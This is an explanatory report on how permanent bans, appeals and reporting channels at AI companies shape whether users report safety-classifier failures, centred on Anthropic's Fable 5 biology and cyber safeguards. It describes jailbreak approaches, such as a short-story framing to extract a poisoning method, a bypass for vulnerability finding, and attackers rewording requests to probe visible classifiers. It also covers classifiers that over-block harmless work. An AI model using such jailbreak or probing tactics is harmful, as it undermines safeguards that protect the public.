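# How permanent bans affect what users tell AI companies about safety failures

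## Safeguards, sanctions and user reports

Companies that run AI services such as ChatGPT and Claude try to keep people from using them to cause harm. They train their models to refuse certain requests, run automated filters over users' messages and the models' answers, and warn, suspend or ban people who break the rules. These measures are called safeguards. Safeguards sometimes block harmless work or let dangerous material through, and companies rely partly on users to report these failures, while also having the power to ban those users permanently.

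The conflict is greatest when a report incriminates the person making it. People often discover that a filter misses dangerous requests because they sent one. Does the risk of a permanent ban keep AI users from reporting safeguard failures, and how much do companies fail to learn as a result? Could companies design penalties, appeals and reporting channels that encourage more of these reports without making misuse less risky for people who intend it?

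### The two errors

Safety classifiers do much of the filtering. They are separate, smaller AI systems that check requests or answers and trigger when something looks dangerous. Anthropic believes its model Claude Fable 5 could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that when a classifier triggers on a biology question to Fable 5, the service re-routes the question to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. Anthropic calls this a fallback, and the user still gets an answer. OpenAI typically responds to a problematic message in ChatGPT by warning the user or blocking the answer, and keeps bans for egregious behavior.

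A false positive is a harmless request that a safeguard blocks, such as a patient asking what a raised value in their blood test results means. Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology queries when it launched Fable 5, so this question was likely to go to the weaker model. An update in August 2026 cut the number of biology queries sent to the weaker model by about 85 percent in Anthropic's own testing. It was meant to allow questions on topics including lab results and symptoms.

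A false negative is a harmful request that a model answers. For example, someone might tell a chatbot that a character in a short story wants to poison a relative without the doctor noticing, ask for a realistic method, and receive one that would work. The short-story framing is a simple jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should block.

For any given classifier, a stricter threshold stops more poisoners but also turns away more patients. Only a classifier that tells the cases apart better can reduce both errors. Anthropic chose a wide safety margin at launch because it judged that misuse in biology could be catastrophic, and it knew that the margin would catch questions that were almost certainly benign. Many false positives therefore do not by themselves show that a safeguard is badly set, since the operator may have chosen that tradeoff deliberately.

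Account enforcement is subject to the same two errors, since a company can suspend someone who followed the rules or leave a harmful account active. A user's account can also affect how their requests are filtered. Anthropic says in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* that it uses "a range of account trust signals", among other things, to block fewer legitimate requests, but it doesn't list the signals. A cautious user may well wonder whether a report that reveals a violation would be one of them.

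The errors also differ in who notices them. The patient sees a notice that the model has switched, knows the question was innocent, and has good reason to complain. Often the only person who knows about a false negative is the one who asked. If that person wanted the poison, they won't report the failure. If they were curious or testing the filter, a useful report has to include the prompt, which may itself break the rules.

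### Where a report can go

A user can report either error to the company through six main routes, some of which link the report to an account much more closely than others.

- The thumbs-down button under an answer. ChatGPT users tap it, choose "Select an issue" and then "Safety or Legal concern", according to OpenAI. In Claude, a thumbs-down sends the company the entire conversation. Anthropic stores it for up to five years and removes the link to the user's ID before using it, as it explains in Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* The button sits inside the user's own session, and the owner of a Team or Enterprise plan can decide whether members may use it at all, as Anthropic's *Managing user feedback settings on Team and Enterprise plans* sets out.
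- A feedback form inside the product. In Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the company asks people whose legitimate work keeps getting blocked to use "Send feedback", and adds that these reports help it narrow the safeguards. This route, too, starts from the account.
- An email to support. A Claude user who wants to contest a warning has to send Anthropic the details of the situation along with account information, so the message identifies its sender.
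- An appeal against a penalty. An appeal can report a false positive at the level of the account, and nobody can make one without naming the account. Anthropic's appeal form opens only to someone who has logged in with the banned account. OpenAI takes appeals by email or through its support desk.
- A bug bounty or vulnerability disclosure program, in which a company invites outsiders to report flaws, sometimes for money. Anthropic and OpenAI run theirs on the outside platforms HackerOne and Bugcrowd. The report itself may not need to name an AI account, though the testing behind it will often have happened in one.
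- A public post, which needs no account with the company. Users complained openly about refused prompts when Fable 5 came out, and Claburn (2026), in *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, made a news story of it for The Register, a technology site.

A report that needs no login can still identify the person reporting. Users can report a shared ChatGPT conversation without signing in, according to OpenAI's *How do I report harmful or illegal content in a shared link?* But the link leads back to the conversation, and OpenAI's *Report Content* says the company will notify "the content owner" of any action it takes. This matters mainly to users who report their own chats rather than a stranger's, because they are the content owners.

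Few reporting routes allow real anonymity. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, meaning any behavior that breaks a safety or security expectation, whether or not it has hurt anyone yet. Three accepted anonymous reports, including Anthropic's HackerOne form but neither of the two OpenAI forms in the survey.

Many reports never reach AI companies for reasons unrelated to fear. Many of the AI researchers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, and many jailbreaks are posted on social media instead. In *Just trying to help report errors*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a new customer describes getting a safety rejection on a third image request. The error message directed them to the help site, but they found no form there for reporting the mistake. In a worse case on Google's forum,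 Khoshbahar asked for help with a locked account in *Account Restricted Without WARNING*, and the reply recommended filing a report through the app's feedback tool. A locked-out user answered that they could not get into the app. Anyone who takes a shortage of reports as evidence of fear has to rule out explanations like these first.

### What makes a ban irreversible

"Permanent" can refer to several properties of a ban, and a ban can be severe in some respects and mild in others. The most obvious property is duration, meaning whether the penalty has an end date.

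The scope of a sanction matters as much, because a user can lose one feature, one product, or every service tied to an account. In early 2026 Google blocked customers who had connected OpenClaw, an outside AI agent, to its coding tool Antigravity. In Khoshbahar's thread, one of them posted a support reply describing a suspension from Antigravity, the Gemini command-line tool and other services that used the same private interface. VentureBeat reported that some users claimed on social media to have lost their whole Google accounts, which would be much worse than losing a coding tool because they would also lose their email.

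Banned users may also lose their past conversations, which a new account would not restore. People banned from Claude can still log in to export their conversations or delete the account, though Anthropic may restrict the export depending on the violation. In *Seeking Advice After ChatGPT Account Deactivation and Pending Privacy Request*, a user whose appeal OpenAI had rejected was still waiting to hear whether any of their archive could be recovered. It held conversations from periods of poor mental health, and the user wrote that losing it "genuinely feels like losing years of my life".

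Banned users may not be able to open a new account either. Someone who deletes a ChatGPT account can sign up again with the same email address after 30 days, but not if OpenAI deactivated the account. How much this restriction affects users depends on whether the company can recognize them when they sign up with a different address. One of the locked-out Google customers planned to subscribe again under a different account.

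An appeal's chance of success can be very different from what the company announces. In Khoshbahar's thread, Google support cited a "zero tolerance policy" and told the user, after a three-week wait, that Google could not reverse the suspension. On February 27, 2026, after a public outcry, Google restored access for everyone it had restricted for using third-party tools, without changing the rule (PiunikaWeb, 2026). These customers had broken a rule about outside software and had not reported any safety problem, so the episode is not evidence about reporting. It does show that users can tell little about how long a ban will last from what the company calls it.

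A short ban can cause damage that remains after access is restored, such as a missed deadline. In *Appeal for API access disabled / Lost access to gemini-cli/Antigravity*, one user wrote that the same restrictions had halted conservation work for a non-profit. Another customer was moving all their data and subscriptions off Google by the fourth day without a reply from support.

Mistaken suspensions leave traces as well. On June 5, 2026 OpenAI wrongly suspended a number of accounts and restored them the same day, according to the status log in Pingoru's *OpenAI incident* (2026), and it then had to repair the effects on subscriptions and credits. Not everyone came back with the rest. In *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, a reply on OpenAI's forum acknowledged the frustration of a user whose appeal might have gone through before the general fix, and explained that an account still suspended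 would probably need an individual review. (The reply dates the mass suspension to July 5, presumably a slip.)

An irreversible sanction is a penalty with no set end and no realistic way to have it lifted. Often it becomes clear only afterwards whether a penalty can realistically be lifted, so a person deciding whether to send a report has to guess.

### Deterrence, chilling and retaliation

A chilling effect, in the sense used here, occurs when people refrain from permitted or useful conduct because they fear a penalty meant for something else. The idea comes from American free-speech law. Penney (2022), in *Understanding Chilling Effects*, credits the legal scholar Frederick Schauer (1978) with the first comprehensive account of it, in *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment*. Schauer's definition, as Penney quotes it, is that "an activity is chilled if people are deterred from participating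 in that act", and in law the deterrent is fear of punishment. That definition alone would also cover people deterred from burglary. Youn (2013), drawing on Schauer, adds that the deterrence of protected speech is an indirect effect of what the government does.

The First Amendment restrains governments, so when the term "chilling effect" is applied to a private AI company, it describes how users behave and gives them no constitutional claim. Chilling effects are also hard to prove. The law-review article *Chill* recounts how the US Supreme Court turned away people who said that Army surveillance of protest groups had inhibited their speech, reasoning that a "subjective" chill was no substitute for a specific objective harm. AI companies have a similar problem in practice, since they can count the reports they receive but not the ones people decided not to send.

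Penney thinks the conventional picture is too narrow and has weak empirical support. He argues that chilled people not only fall silent but also shift toward saying what seems socially acceptable. If that holds for AI users, companies should expect some of them to clean up their reports by leaving out the offending prompt, which makes the reports much harder to act on.

A hobbyist might stumble on a jailbreak, try it on several dangerous topics to confirm that it works, and think about telling the company. The company bans accounts to deter misuse, and the policy works as intended if it deters someone who wanted the dangerous answers. But fear of a ban could also stop the hobbyist from writing in, and the company would then lose a report it would have wanted.

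Suppose the hobbyist sends the report anyway and loses the account. Retaliation is a penalty that a company imposes because someone reported a problem, so a ban for the jailbreaking that the report exposed is not retaliation. Other users who hear about the ban may still conclude that reporting can get them banned. A company can therefore keep a promise never to retaliate and still discourage reports, because it remains free to punish whatever a report reveals.

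The motive for a ban is hard to establish from outside. One participant in Khoshbahar's thread alleged that Google had banned their forum account shortly after they politely asked why a staff message about the lockouts had disappeared. The timing is consistent with either retaliation or an automated moderation filter, and the only evidence is the user's own report.

OpenAI warns in *Transparency & content moderation* that it may also act against people who abuse the complaints process, for instance by sending "manifestly unfounded notices". A company that receives many junk complaints has good reason for such a rule. But a user who is not sure whether a strange answer counts as a safety failure cannot know in advance how OpenAI will judge the complaint, and may decide not to send it.

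## How a complaint corrects a miscalibrated safeguard

A safeguard is miscalibrated when its threshold produces more errors of one kind than the company running it intends, or would accept if it knew. A company can't correct errors it doesn't know about, and user complaints are one way it learns of them.

### From trigger to retraining

In the earlier example, a patient's question about a blood test wrongly triggers a biology classifier. Using that mistake to improve the classifier takes seven steps, and the process can fail at any of them.

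1. The classifier triggers, and the question goes to a weaker model. A dangerous answer that gets through triggers nothing, so the correction of a missed harm usually has to start with a person who spots it.
2. The patient notices. If the app gives no sign of the switch, the patient sees only a disappointing answer and has nothing to object to.
3. The patient decides that the block was a mistake. People who don't know what a safeguard is for may put up with errors, or complain about blocks that the company wanted.
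4. The patient reports it. If they reword the question, give up, or keep quiet for fear of losing the account, the company has a record of a trigger and no objection to it.
5. The company labels the case as a false positive or a correct block. It learns nothing from reports it ignores, but if it believes every report, people with bad intentions can complain until the filter loosens.
6. The company rewrites the classifier's rules or adds training examples, and retrains it. Otherwise the next patient with the same question runs into the same block.
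7. The company tests the new version on both harmless and harmful requests. Without that test, it may get rid of false positives by letting dangerous requests through.

Users can tell whether a block is a mistake only if they know what the company meant to block. Anthropic has published a detailed list for cybersecurity. Its classifiers for Claude Fable 5 should allow debugging, log analysis and taking malware apart to see how it works, and Anthropic says any blocks there are likely to be false positives. Anthropic expects to block penetration testing, in which security professionals attack a client's systems with permission, until it can limit access to people it trusts. The safeguard is therefore working as designed when a penetration tester's request falls back to a weaker model.

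Sometimes a user has to investigate to find out what triggered a safeguard. In June 2026 Mike Famulare, a disease-modeling researcher at the Gates Foundation, reported that Fable 5's classifier triggered at the start of essentially every session on his account. Claburn recounts that in one session Famulare had typed only "hello!". *Claude Fable 5's Silent Fallback* (2026), a post by Hyrax, a company that sells code-review software, describes his diagnosis. The classifier was apparently reacting to text that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, sends with every request, including the names of databases he had connected, one of which contained "Global Burden of Disease".

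Hyrax is a weak source, but the diagnosis fits Anthropic's own account of its filters. Anthropic tells users that they check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory, so something a user never typed can cause a block. If Famulare was right, his complaint also gave Anthropic a probable cause, and fixing it would have helped other researchers with epidemiology databases.

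### Why a company's own logs are not enough

Anthropic could have found the "hello!" case without Famulare, because anyone reading the log would see that the message was harmless. It also has plenty to read. To use Fable 5, everyone must let Anthropic keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. (Some organizations that test AI models held back their private test questions for that reason, so the logging itself cost Anthropic some outside scrutiny.)

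Most biology requests are harder to judge from a log. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A drug chemist and a poisoner could ask about those components in the same words. In cybersecurity, Anthropic writes, legitimate and harmful uses of the riskier techniques differ in their context: "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" The request often doesn't include that information. A complaint can supply it, although the company still has to decide whether to believe the complaint.

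Counting triggers doesn't solve this problem. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic said that its classifiers triggered in less than five percent of sessions on average. Claburn asked the company to quantify the refusals and got no immediate answer. The five percent figure would be the same whether nearly all of those triggers were mistakes or hardly any were.

Missed harms are even harder to find in logs, because no safeguard triggered to flag them. Companies do search for them. Anthropic, for example, analyzes patterns of misuse after the fact and has experts attack its safeguards. But outsiders found the best-documented case of the summer. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) recounts that researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one instance, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic considered the bypass minor because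 weaker models could do the same things. It still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases, and later opened a program for similar reports.

The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, so a report about a missed harm can create false positives for other people, who then have to report them. Amazon's experience is also weak evidence of whether ordinary users would report safety failures. Amazon works with Anthropic on cybersecurity, and its researchers were in a much stronger position than a hobbyist who could lose their only account.

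### The safeguard that users could not see

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, one of its safeguards gave users no sign that it had triggered. It applied to requests for help developing the most advanced language models, such as building the infrastructure to train them. Anthropic's terms already prohibited using Claude to build competing models. Anthropic wrote in the original system card, which describes the model's safety testing, that the safeguards "will not be visible to the user", wording preserved by the developer Simon Willison (2026).

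Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but less well. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi quotes the methods Anthropic listed, which included changing the prompt, steering vectors (which alter the model's internal activity as it works), and light retraining of only a small part of the model. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organizations.

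A university researcher whose harmless question about training software triggered the safeguard would get a plausible but worse answer, and would probably conclude that the model was bad at this kind of work or that they had asked badly. Neither conclusion leads to a report, so Anthropic could have received no complaints about individual answers whether the safeguard was always right or always wrong.

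People could object to the policy, though, and they knew about it only because Anthropic had disclosed it in a paragraph of a 319-page document. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the protests began within hours. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, called the hidden limits "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called them "secret sabotage". Critics also worried that academics could no longer benchmark the model or do public-interest research with it, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. A comparison between two models is misleading if one of them is secretly limited.

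Anthropic gave way on the evening of June 10 and announced that flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. Developers using its programming interface (the API) would also get a reason for each refusal. Anthropic called the invisible design "the wrong tradeoff" and apologized. It warned that false positives would increase while it improved the classifiers, and asked users to report them. They could run the feedback command in Claude Code, click thumbs-down on the fallback in the Claude app, or fill in an appeal form for API requests.

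The episode is good evidence that public pressure can change a safeguard quickly, but much weaker evidence that private reports from ordinary users can. Several of the loudest critics were well known, complained in public, and could criticize the policy without admitting to anything. A user who now wants to contest one of these flags may have to explain what they were building, and if it could compete with Claude, the explanation might reveal a breach of Anthropic's terms.

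Users can also miss a notice. The revised version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the web, desktop and mobile apps show users which model answered. Some other interfaces record an event in the session whenever a fallback occurs. Famulare's bug report described the switch in Claude Code as silent, and people evaluating Fable 5 there had to search for a separate log entry to find out which model had answered, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. A company that relies on complaints needs to put the notice where affected users will see it.

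### The case for hiding a safeguard

Anthropic originally hid the safeguard to make it harder to probe. An attacker who sees a block knows that the attempt has failed and can keep rewording the request until the notice stops appearing. If the safeguard is hidden, they have to judge from the quality of each answer whether they have got past it, which is slower and less certain. Anthropic argued that it could therefore aim a hidden safeguard at a narrower set of requests and release the model quickly with very few false positives. It expected that a visible safeguard would have to block more harmless requests to withstand the probing.

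This is a serious argument, and making the safeguard visible probably did cause more harmless users to be wrongly blocked. But "very few false positives" was Anthropic's own assessment, and the people best placed to contradict it didn't know when they had been affected. Once the safeguard was visible, users could report its mistakes. For a company that wants to learn where its classifier goes wrong, that can justify the extra mistakes, provided that people do report them and that the extra probing doesn't get much past the classifier.

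Anthropic also charges for some requests that it blocks before the model has produced any output, to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around the safeguards, according to its developer guide *Refusals and fallback*. The charge applies to biology, frontier AI development and attempts to extract the model's reasoning, the categories where Anthropic measured low volumes of false positives as of September 2026. A biologist whose harmless question triggers the classifier may therefore pay for the refusal. If Anthropic's measurements depend partly on user complaints, a category could appear to have few false positives only because users who were wrongly blocked have stopped complaining.

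### What changed for biology

Fable 5's biology safeguard was visible from the start, and users objected to it immediately. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, complained that the word "cancer" triggered it. A writer for Understanding AI asked "What is protein?" and got the weaker model, though the same question received a normal answer by the time the article came out. Other people filed bug reports about requests unrelated to weapons, such as help with a security architect's résumé. Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Anthropic acknowledged many user complaints that they were too broad.

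On August 7, about two months after the launch, Anthropic announced the update that cut biology fallbacks by about 85 percent in its own tests. The work closely followed the later steps of the correction process. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the rules that separate allowed from blocked content, and described harmless uses in detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company for feedback on the changes, produced new training data from the revised rules, and retrained the classifier. Then it verified that the new version still generally triggered on harmful content and on research that could be used for either medicine or weapons.

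The 85 percent figure counts fallbacks, not errors, so it doesn't show how many of the blocks that disappeared were mistakes. Anthropic says the update substantially reduces false positives, which is very plausible given how much the safeguard had been blocking. But for its tests, it reports the drop in fallbacks without error rates from before and after the update.

It is also unclear how much user complaints contributed. Anthropic credits the rewritten rules, the experts' feedback and the retraining, and publishes no figure for what user reports added. It has told users several times that their reports help it tune the classifiers, and there is no particular reason to doubt that. But Anthropic knew from the start that it was blocking almost all biology questions and had promised at launch to reduce false positives, so it would probably have narrowed the safeguard even without complaints.

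User reports were more likely to matter for mistakes that Anthropic had not foreseen. It didn't need an immunologist to report that biology questions were being blocked, but it may well have needed Famulare to learn that a database's name could get a greeting blocked. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing how many of its new training examples came from user reports, or which rule changes began with one.

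Some complaints would not have led to a looser classifier no matter how many people made them. Fable 5 still falls back when asked about virology, toxicology and molecular design, because Anthropic considers the model's help in those fields too dangerous to offer to everyone. For people who do legitimate work in such fields, Anthropic instead checks who they are and gives them more permissive access. The check provides some of the context that a classifier can't get from the text of a question.

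### What a fallback leaves in place

When a question falls back to a weaker model, the user gets a somewhat worse answer but keeps the account. They can still click thumbs-down on the conversation that would show Anthropic what went wrong. A banned user loses those feedback tools and is left with the appeal form, where someone trying to get an account back has little reason to discuss a badly set filter.

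Fallbacks can also reduce the number of reports, even among users who aren't afraid to complain, because the weaker model's answer is often good enough. If it isn't, the user can rephrase the question. Anthropic tells people who want to return to Fable that editing the previous message before retrying "often helps". A patient who does that gets an explanation of the blood test and may never click the button, which leaves one more undisputed trigger in Anthropic's records.

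## What AI companies do to accounts that break the rules

Users who admit to a violation in a safety report risk the company's penalties, which range from a warning to the loss of their account.

Anthropic and OpenAI both forbid the kind of jailbreak that the hobbyist in the earlier example wanted to report. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits intentionally bypassing its products' guardrails "without prior authorization from Anthropic", and gives jailbreaking as an example. It makes no exception for people who report what they find. OpenAI's help page about account penalties lists attempts to bypass safety filters as a reason for a warning, and circumventing security controls as a reason for closing an account. A jailbreak could count as either, so someone who has got past a filter can't tell which penalty to expect.

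### The written rules compared

The table compares the rules at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Anthropic's entries come from its Usage Policy, its help page on bans, and its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which is its contract with individual users. Google's entries reflect a public statement of November 30, 2026, which Sharma (2026) reported for the technology site Android Authority in *A Google account ban just went viral*.

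| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google (Gemini and Antigravity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a warning come first? | Possibly; Anthropic doesn't promise one | For some violations | Yes, as Google's standard approach |
| Are there timed suspensions? | Anthropic may suspend access; its policy gives no lengths | Yes, "temporary safety suspensions" | The statement doesn't address this |
| What can end access? | Repeated policy violations, a breach of the terms, or creating the account in an unsupported location | Policy violations, repeated misuse, or failing to fix a problem after a warning | Breaking the prohibited-use policies |
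| How far does the penalty reach? | Anthropic's products and services | The OpenAI account | The misused service, not the rest of the Google account |
| Does the user get a reason? | Anthropic doesn't promise one | Yes, in the notice | The statement doesn't address this |
| What happens to the user's data? | The user can usually export it; Anthropic may also delete it | The help page doesn't address this | Data in other Google services stays available |
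| Is there an appeal? | Yes, through a form after logging in | Yes, through a link in the notice or a form | Yes, a form for suspended Google accounts |
| Can the user return? | Only if Anthropic lifts the ban; using another account breaks the rules | If an appeal succeeds | The statement doesn't address this |

None of these companies guarantees a warning. Anthropic can immediately terminate an account when it suspects a violation, and its contract lets it act without notice when it believes a user has broken the terms. OpenAI gives people a chance to correct some violations but doesn't list which ones. Google described its normal practice but didn't commit to following it.

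Google's statement is also hard to reconcile with the lockouts of early 2026, when customers who had connected OpenClaw to Antigravity complained that they had received no warning. Sharma notes that Antigravity's terms let Google suspend access to it and to the Gemini command-line tool when someone uses a login through outside coding tools. Either Google has changed its practice since then or it makes an exception for this violation. Confining the penalty to one service still helps anyone whose Google account also holds their email, but that limit applies only to penalties for misuse. Google issued the statement after its anti-hijacking systems mistakenly locked a developer out of an entire account, and those systems can still do that to other people.

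Users banned by Anthropic may not open a new account or use an existing one, and a friend who lends them an account also breaks the rules. Anthropic gives no refund when it ends a subscription because of a violation. If it ends one for any other reason, it refunds the unused part to people who subscribed through its website.

The contract also disclaims liability for suspending anyone's access and caps Anthropic's total liability at the greater of $100 or the user's last six months of payments. A freelancer who lost a client because of a mistaken ban would recover very little under those terms, although some jurisdictions don't allow such limits.

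Banned users can usually still export their conversations, but the contract allows Anthropic to delete everything associated with an account once access ends. A user deciding whether to risk losing an account might reasonably export the data first.

### OpenAI's temporary safety suspensions

OpenAI's temporary safety suspensions limit a user's access to its services in cases involving violence or child safety. In cases involving violence, ChatGPT may also end the conversation. The user receives an email with instructions and a link for appealing, and OpenAI says that a suspension does not by itself mean the account is permanently closed. Its general help page doesn't give the length of a suspension.

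Timed suspensions may be a fairly new penalty. In June 2026 OpenAI told users that it might temporarily suspend an account that looked compromised, to protect the owner, but it listed no timed penalty for breaking the rules. A month later, OpenAI's *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?* mentioned only "further restrictions or permanent account deactivation" for people who kept violating its policies after a warning. "Further restrictions" could have included timed suspensions, so OpenAI may have used them before describing them.

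OpenAI also lists facilitating violence and exploiting children as examples of conduct that can lead to a permanent ban. Temporary bans are presumably for less serious or less clear cases, such as a threat that might be part of a short story. OpenAI says that discussing a sensitive topic won't by itself lead to a permanent ban.

A person who sends ChatGPT violent prompts to see whether the filters catch them could also face consequences outside the service. OpenAI explains in *Our commitment to community safety* that it investigates cases more deeply when they show signs of serious real-world harm, and notifies law enforcement when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk to others. Its criteria are flexible because a dangerous person may not spell out the target, means and timing of an attack. That is sensible, but a realistic test prompt could therefore look like a real plan.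 Anthropic reserves the right in its consumer terms to report users' information to law enforcement at its sole discretion.

### Penalties that leave the account open

The fallback to a weaker model is the mildest response. Anthropic tells users in its policy that encountering a block "does not by itself indicate a violation", so the patient who asked about a blood test can complain about the block without admitting wrongdoing.

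Anthropic may also "throttle" or "limit" someone's access, a penalty between a block and a suspension. Throttling usually means slowing a user's requests or allowing fewer of them, but Anthropic doesn't explain in its policy when it does this or for how long. Disabling one service, as Google does, is also an intermediate penalty, at least for people whose work doesn't depend on that service.

Some measures apply to a group instead of a person. For businesses that use Claude through the API, Anthropic bases warnings on the amount of violating behavior across the API account, so a developer whose app has thousands of users could receive a warning for what a few of them typed. Anthropic can also pause an entire organization because of unusual activity while its members' own accounts remain in good standing. Members see a notice when they log in and can request a review.

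An employee who discovers a jailbreak at work could therefore get uninvolved colleagues locked out by repeating the attack to check that it works. The repeated attempts might look like unusual activity and trigger a pause.

### Verified access for professionals

Anthropic relaxes its filters for some people whose legitimate work would otherwise keep triggering them. Its Cyber Verification Program does this for security professionals, and a separate program covers the life sciences. The cybersecurity program has three levels: Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access. A red team attacks a system with permission in order to find its weaknesses. Independent researchers and bug bounty hunters with a paid plan may apply as individuals, but only for Defense, so someone who does red-team work alone can't get Red Team access.

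Applicants have to prove their identity, describe their security work and attest that they have certain protections. Anthropic aims to answer within seven business days. It considers where an organization operates and whom it serves, and is more cautious about organizations that work mainly for military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. For Specialized Access, it reviews every organization in depth together with the US government.

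In return, members must let Anthropic retain their data so that it can monitor them more closely for misuse, with exceptions for some organizations. Defense members also have until December 15, 2026 to adopt phishing-resistant login methods and stop using API keys, the long-lived passwords that programs use to reach Claude. Until then, their keys expire every seven days.

Verification should make some safety reports easier to send. A security professional who has already explained to Anthropic why they validate exploits can complain about a blocked request without having to show that they aren't a criminal. But all of Anthropic's Usage Policy still applies to them, including the rule against jailbreaks, and Anthropic may narrow or withdraw their special access. A verified researcher who reports an unauthorized jailbreak could lose that access even if they keep their account.

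The program also gives malware analysts a reason to apply for an exemption instead of reporting a mistake. As described earlier, Anthropic considers blocks on taking malware apart with Fable 5 to be likely false positives. Yet on the program's page, Anthropic warns that the filters on its generally available models may interrupt malware analysis, and directs professionals whose work is blocked to apply. An analyst who is accepted solves their own problem, but unless they also report the block, Anthropic may keep blocking other analysts by mistake.

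### Bans for reasons other than harmful use

People can lose an account without asking for anything dangerous. OpenAI may disable one when the owner doesn't complete a required identity or age check. In June 2026, for example, users in Italy had 60 days to complete an age check, and OpenAI disabled the accounts of those who missed the deadline until they completed it.

In October 2026, some Claude users reported bans with no obvious remedy. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned* (2026) collected complaints from people whom Anthropic had required to verify their identity through Persona, a service that photographs a document and scans the user's face. They said they were banned immediately after uploading a Russian passport.

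Russia isn't on Anthropic's list of supported countries, but not all of these people lived there. One was a Russian citizen on a four-year visa in New Zealand, which is on the list. Anthropic had charged him for his subscription two days before the ban. Others described similar problems in Georgia and Armenia. A user in Georgia published the notice, in which Anthropic wrote that its automated systems had detected "a large number of signals" violating the Usage Policy and that its team had confirmed the finding. The notice didn't identify the rule or the signals. Another user appealed without success and could only export their chats.

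Anthropic had not commented on the complaints when Meduza published its article on October 29, so it had not confirmed that Russian documents triggered the bans or that it treats citizenship as a reason for one. Its regions policy lists countries and doesn't mention nationality. Earlier that month, users connecting from Russia and other unsupported regions through VPNs, which disguise a user's location, had also reported blocks. Anthropic might therefore have already suspected a user's location, and this might have prompted both the identity check and the ban.

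Some people with Chinese passports passed the check even though Anthropic doesn't support China either, which is evidence against a simple rule based on nationality. People whose Russian passports caused no trouble would also have had little reason to post about it. The timing in several reports still makes the passport a plausible trigger.

Such a vague notice can discourage reporting even if Anthropic never punishes anyone for a report. Someone might report a jailbreak, upload a passport a week later and then lose their account. They couldn't tell from the notice whether the cause was the jailbreak, the passport or something else, and neither they nor their friends could rule out that the report had played a part.

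### Anthropic's rule against abusing Claude

On October 8, 2026, Anthropic announced a rule prohibiting "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models", which took effect on November 12. The rule could worry people who complain angrily. Anthropic has been looking into whether its models could have moral status and says it is highly uncertain about the answer.

Anthropic intends its rule against abusive or cruel behavior toward Claude for "extreme cases" in which people are repeatedly cruel with no discernible purpose, according to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model*. Kimmins (2026) reported in *AI Giant Bans Users Who Bully Its Chatbot* that the company excluded common kinds of frustration and pushback, dark themes in creative work, and model testing and research.

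The main penalty for persistently abusing Claude is the end of the conversation. In August 2025, Anthropic gave Claude the ability to end such chats, and the feature works in the Claude app and Claude Code. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic Says You Can't Be Cruel to Claude Anymore* (2026), citing The Verge, reports that Anthropic had not confirmed whether repeat offenders could also lose their accounts. *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* (Sood, 2026) notes that the available wording doesn't explicitly mention bans.

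The rule against abusing Claude is part of Anthropic's Usage Policy. The introduction allows Anthropic to suspend or terminate the access of anyone it suspects of violating any part of the policy. Under these terms, a user could lose an account for abusing Claude, though Anthropic has given no sign that this would be its usual response.

An angry complaint is very unlikely to break the rule. A furious email to Anthropic's staff falls outside it because the email isn't directed at a model. Swearing at Claude after the tenth wrongly blocked question is the ordinary frustration that Anthropic excluded, and a complaint about a block has a purpose, so it isn't "needless". A user who kept insulting Claude for an hour after making the point would be at greater risk, because Anthropic hasn't said precisely what counts as "sustained" or "needless".

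The exclusions are in Anthropic's announcement but not in the Usage Policy, so a user who reads only the policy won't see them. Reporting a safety failure with a thumbs-down would also send Anthropic any insults the user wrote in that chat, so a user who lost their temper before noticing a real failure may prefer not to report it.

OpenAI's rules on contacting its support staff are more likely to apply to an angry complaint. OpenAI counts threats, repeated unwelcome conduct and "disparaging or derogatory language" as abuse of its support channels, and excessive messages and duplicate cases can count as disruption. The possible responses range from a warning or merging related requests to permanent loss of access to OpenAI's products. OpenAI has good reason to protect its staff, and it is unlikely to ban someone for one rude sentence. But a person who gets no answer to a safety report and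 sends it three more times, more angrily each time, is doing several things OpenAI warns about.

### Whether a report can count against its sender

Anthropic's general terms don't promise ordinary users that it won't use their safety reports against them. The Usage Policy asks people to report harmful answers by email or with the thumbs-down button but offers them no protection if they do. Under the consumer terms, Anthropic may use feedback "however we choose" and may train its models on the related conversation even if the user has opted out of training.

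Anthropic unlinks thumbs-down feedback from the user's ID before using it, so a click is less likely to lead to a ban. But this is a privacy measure, and Anthropic can still penalize the account if its other systems flag the same conversation.

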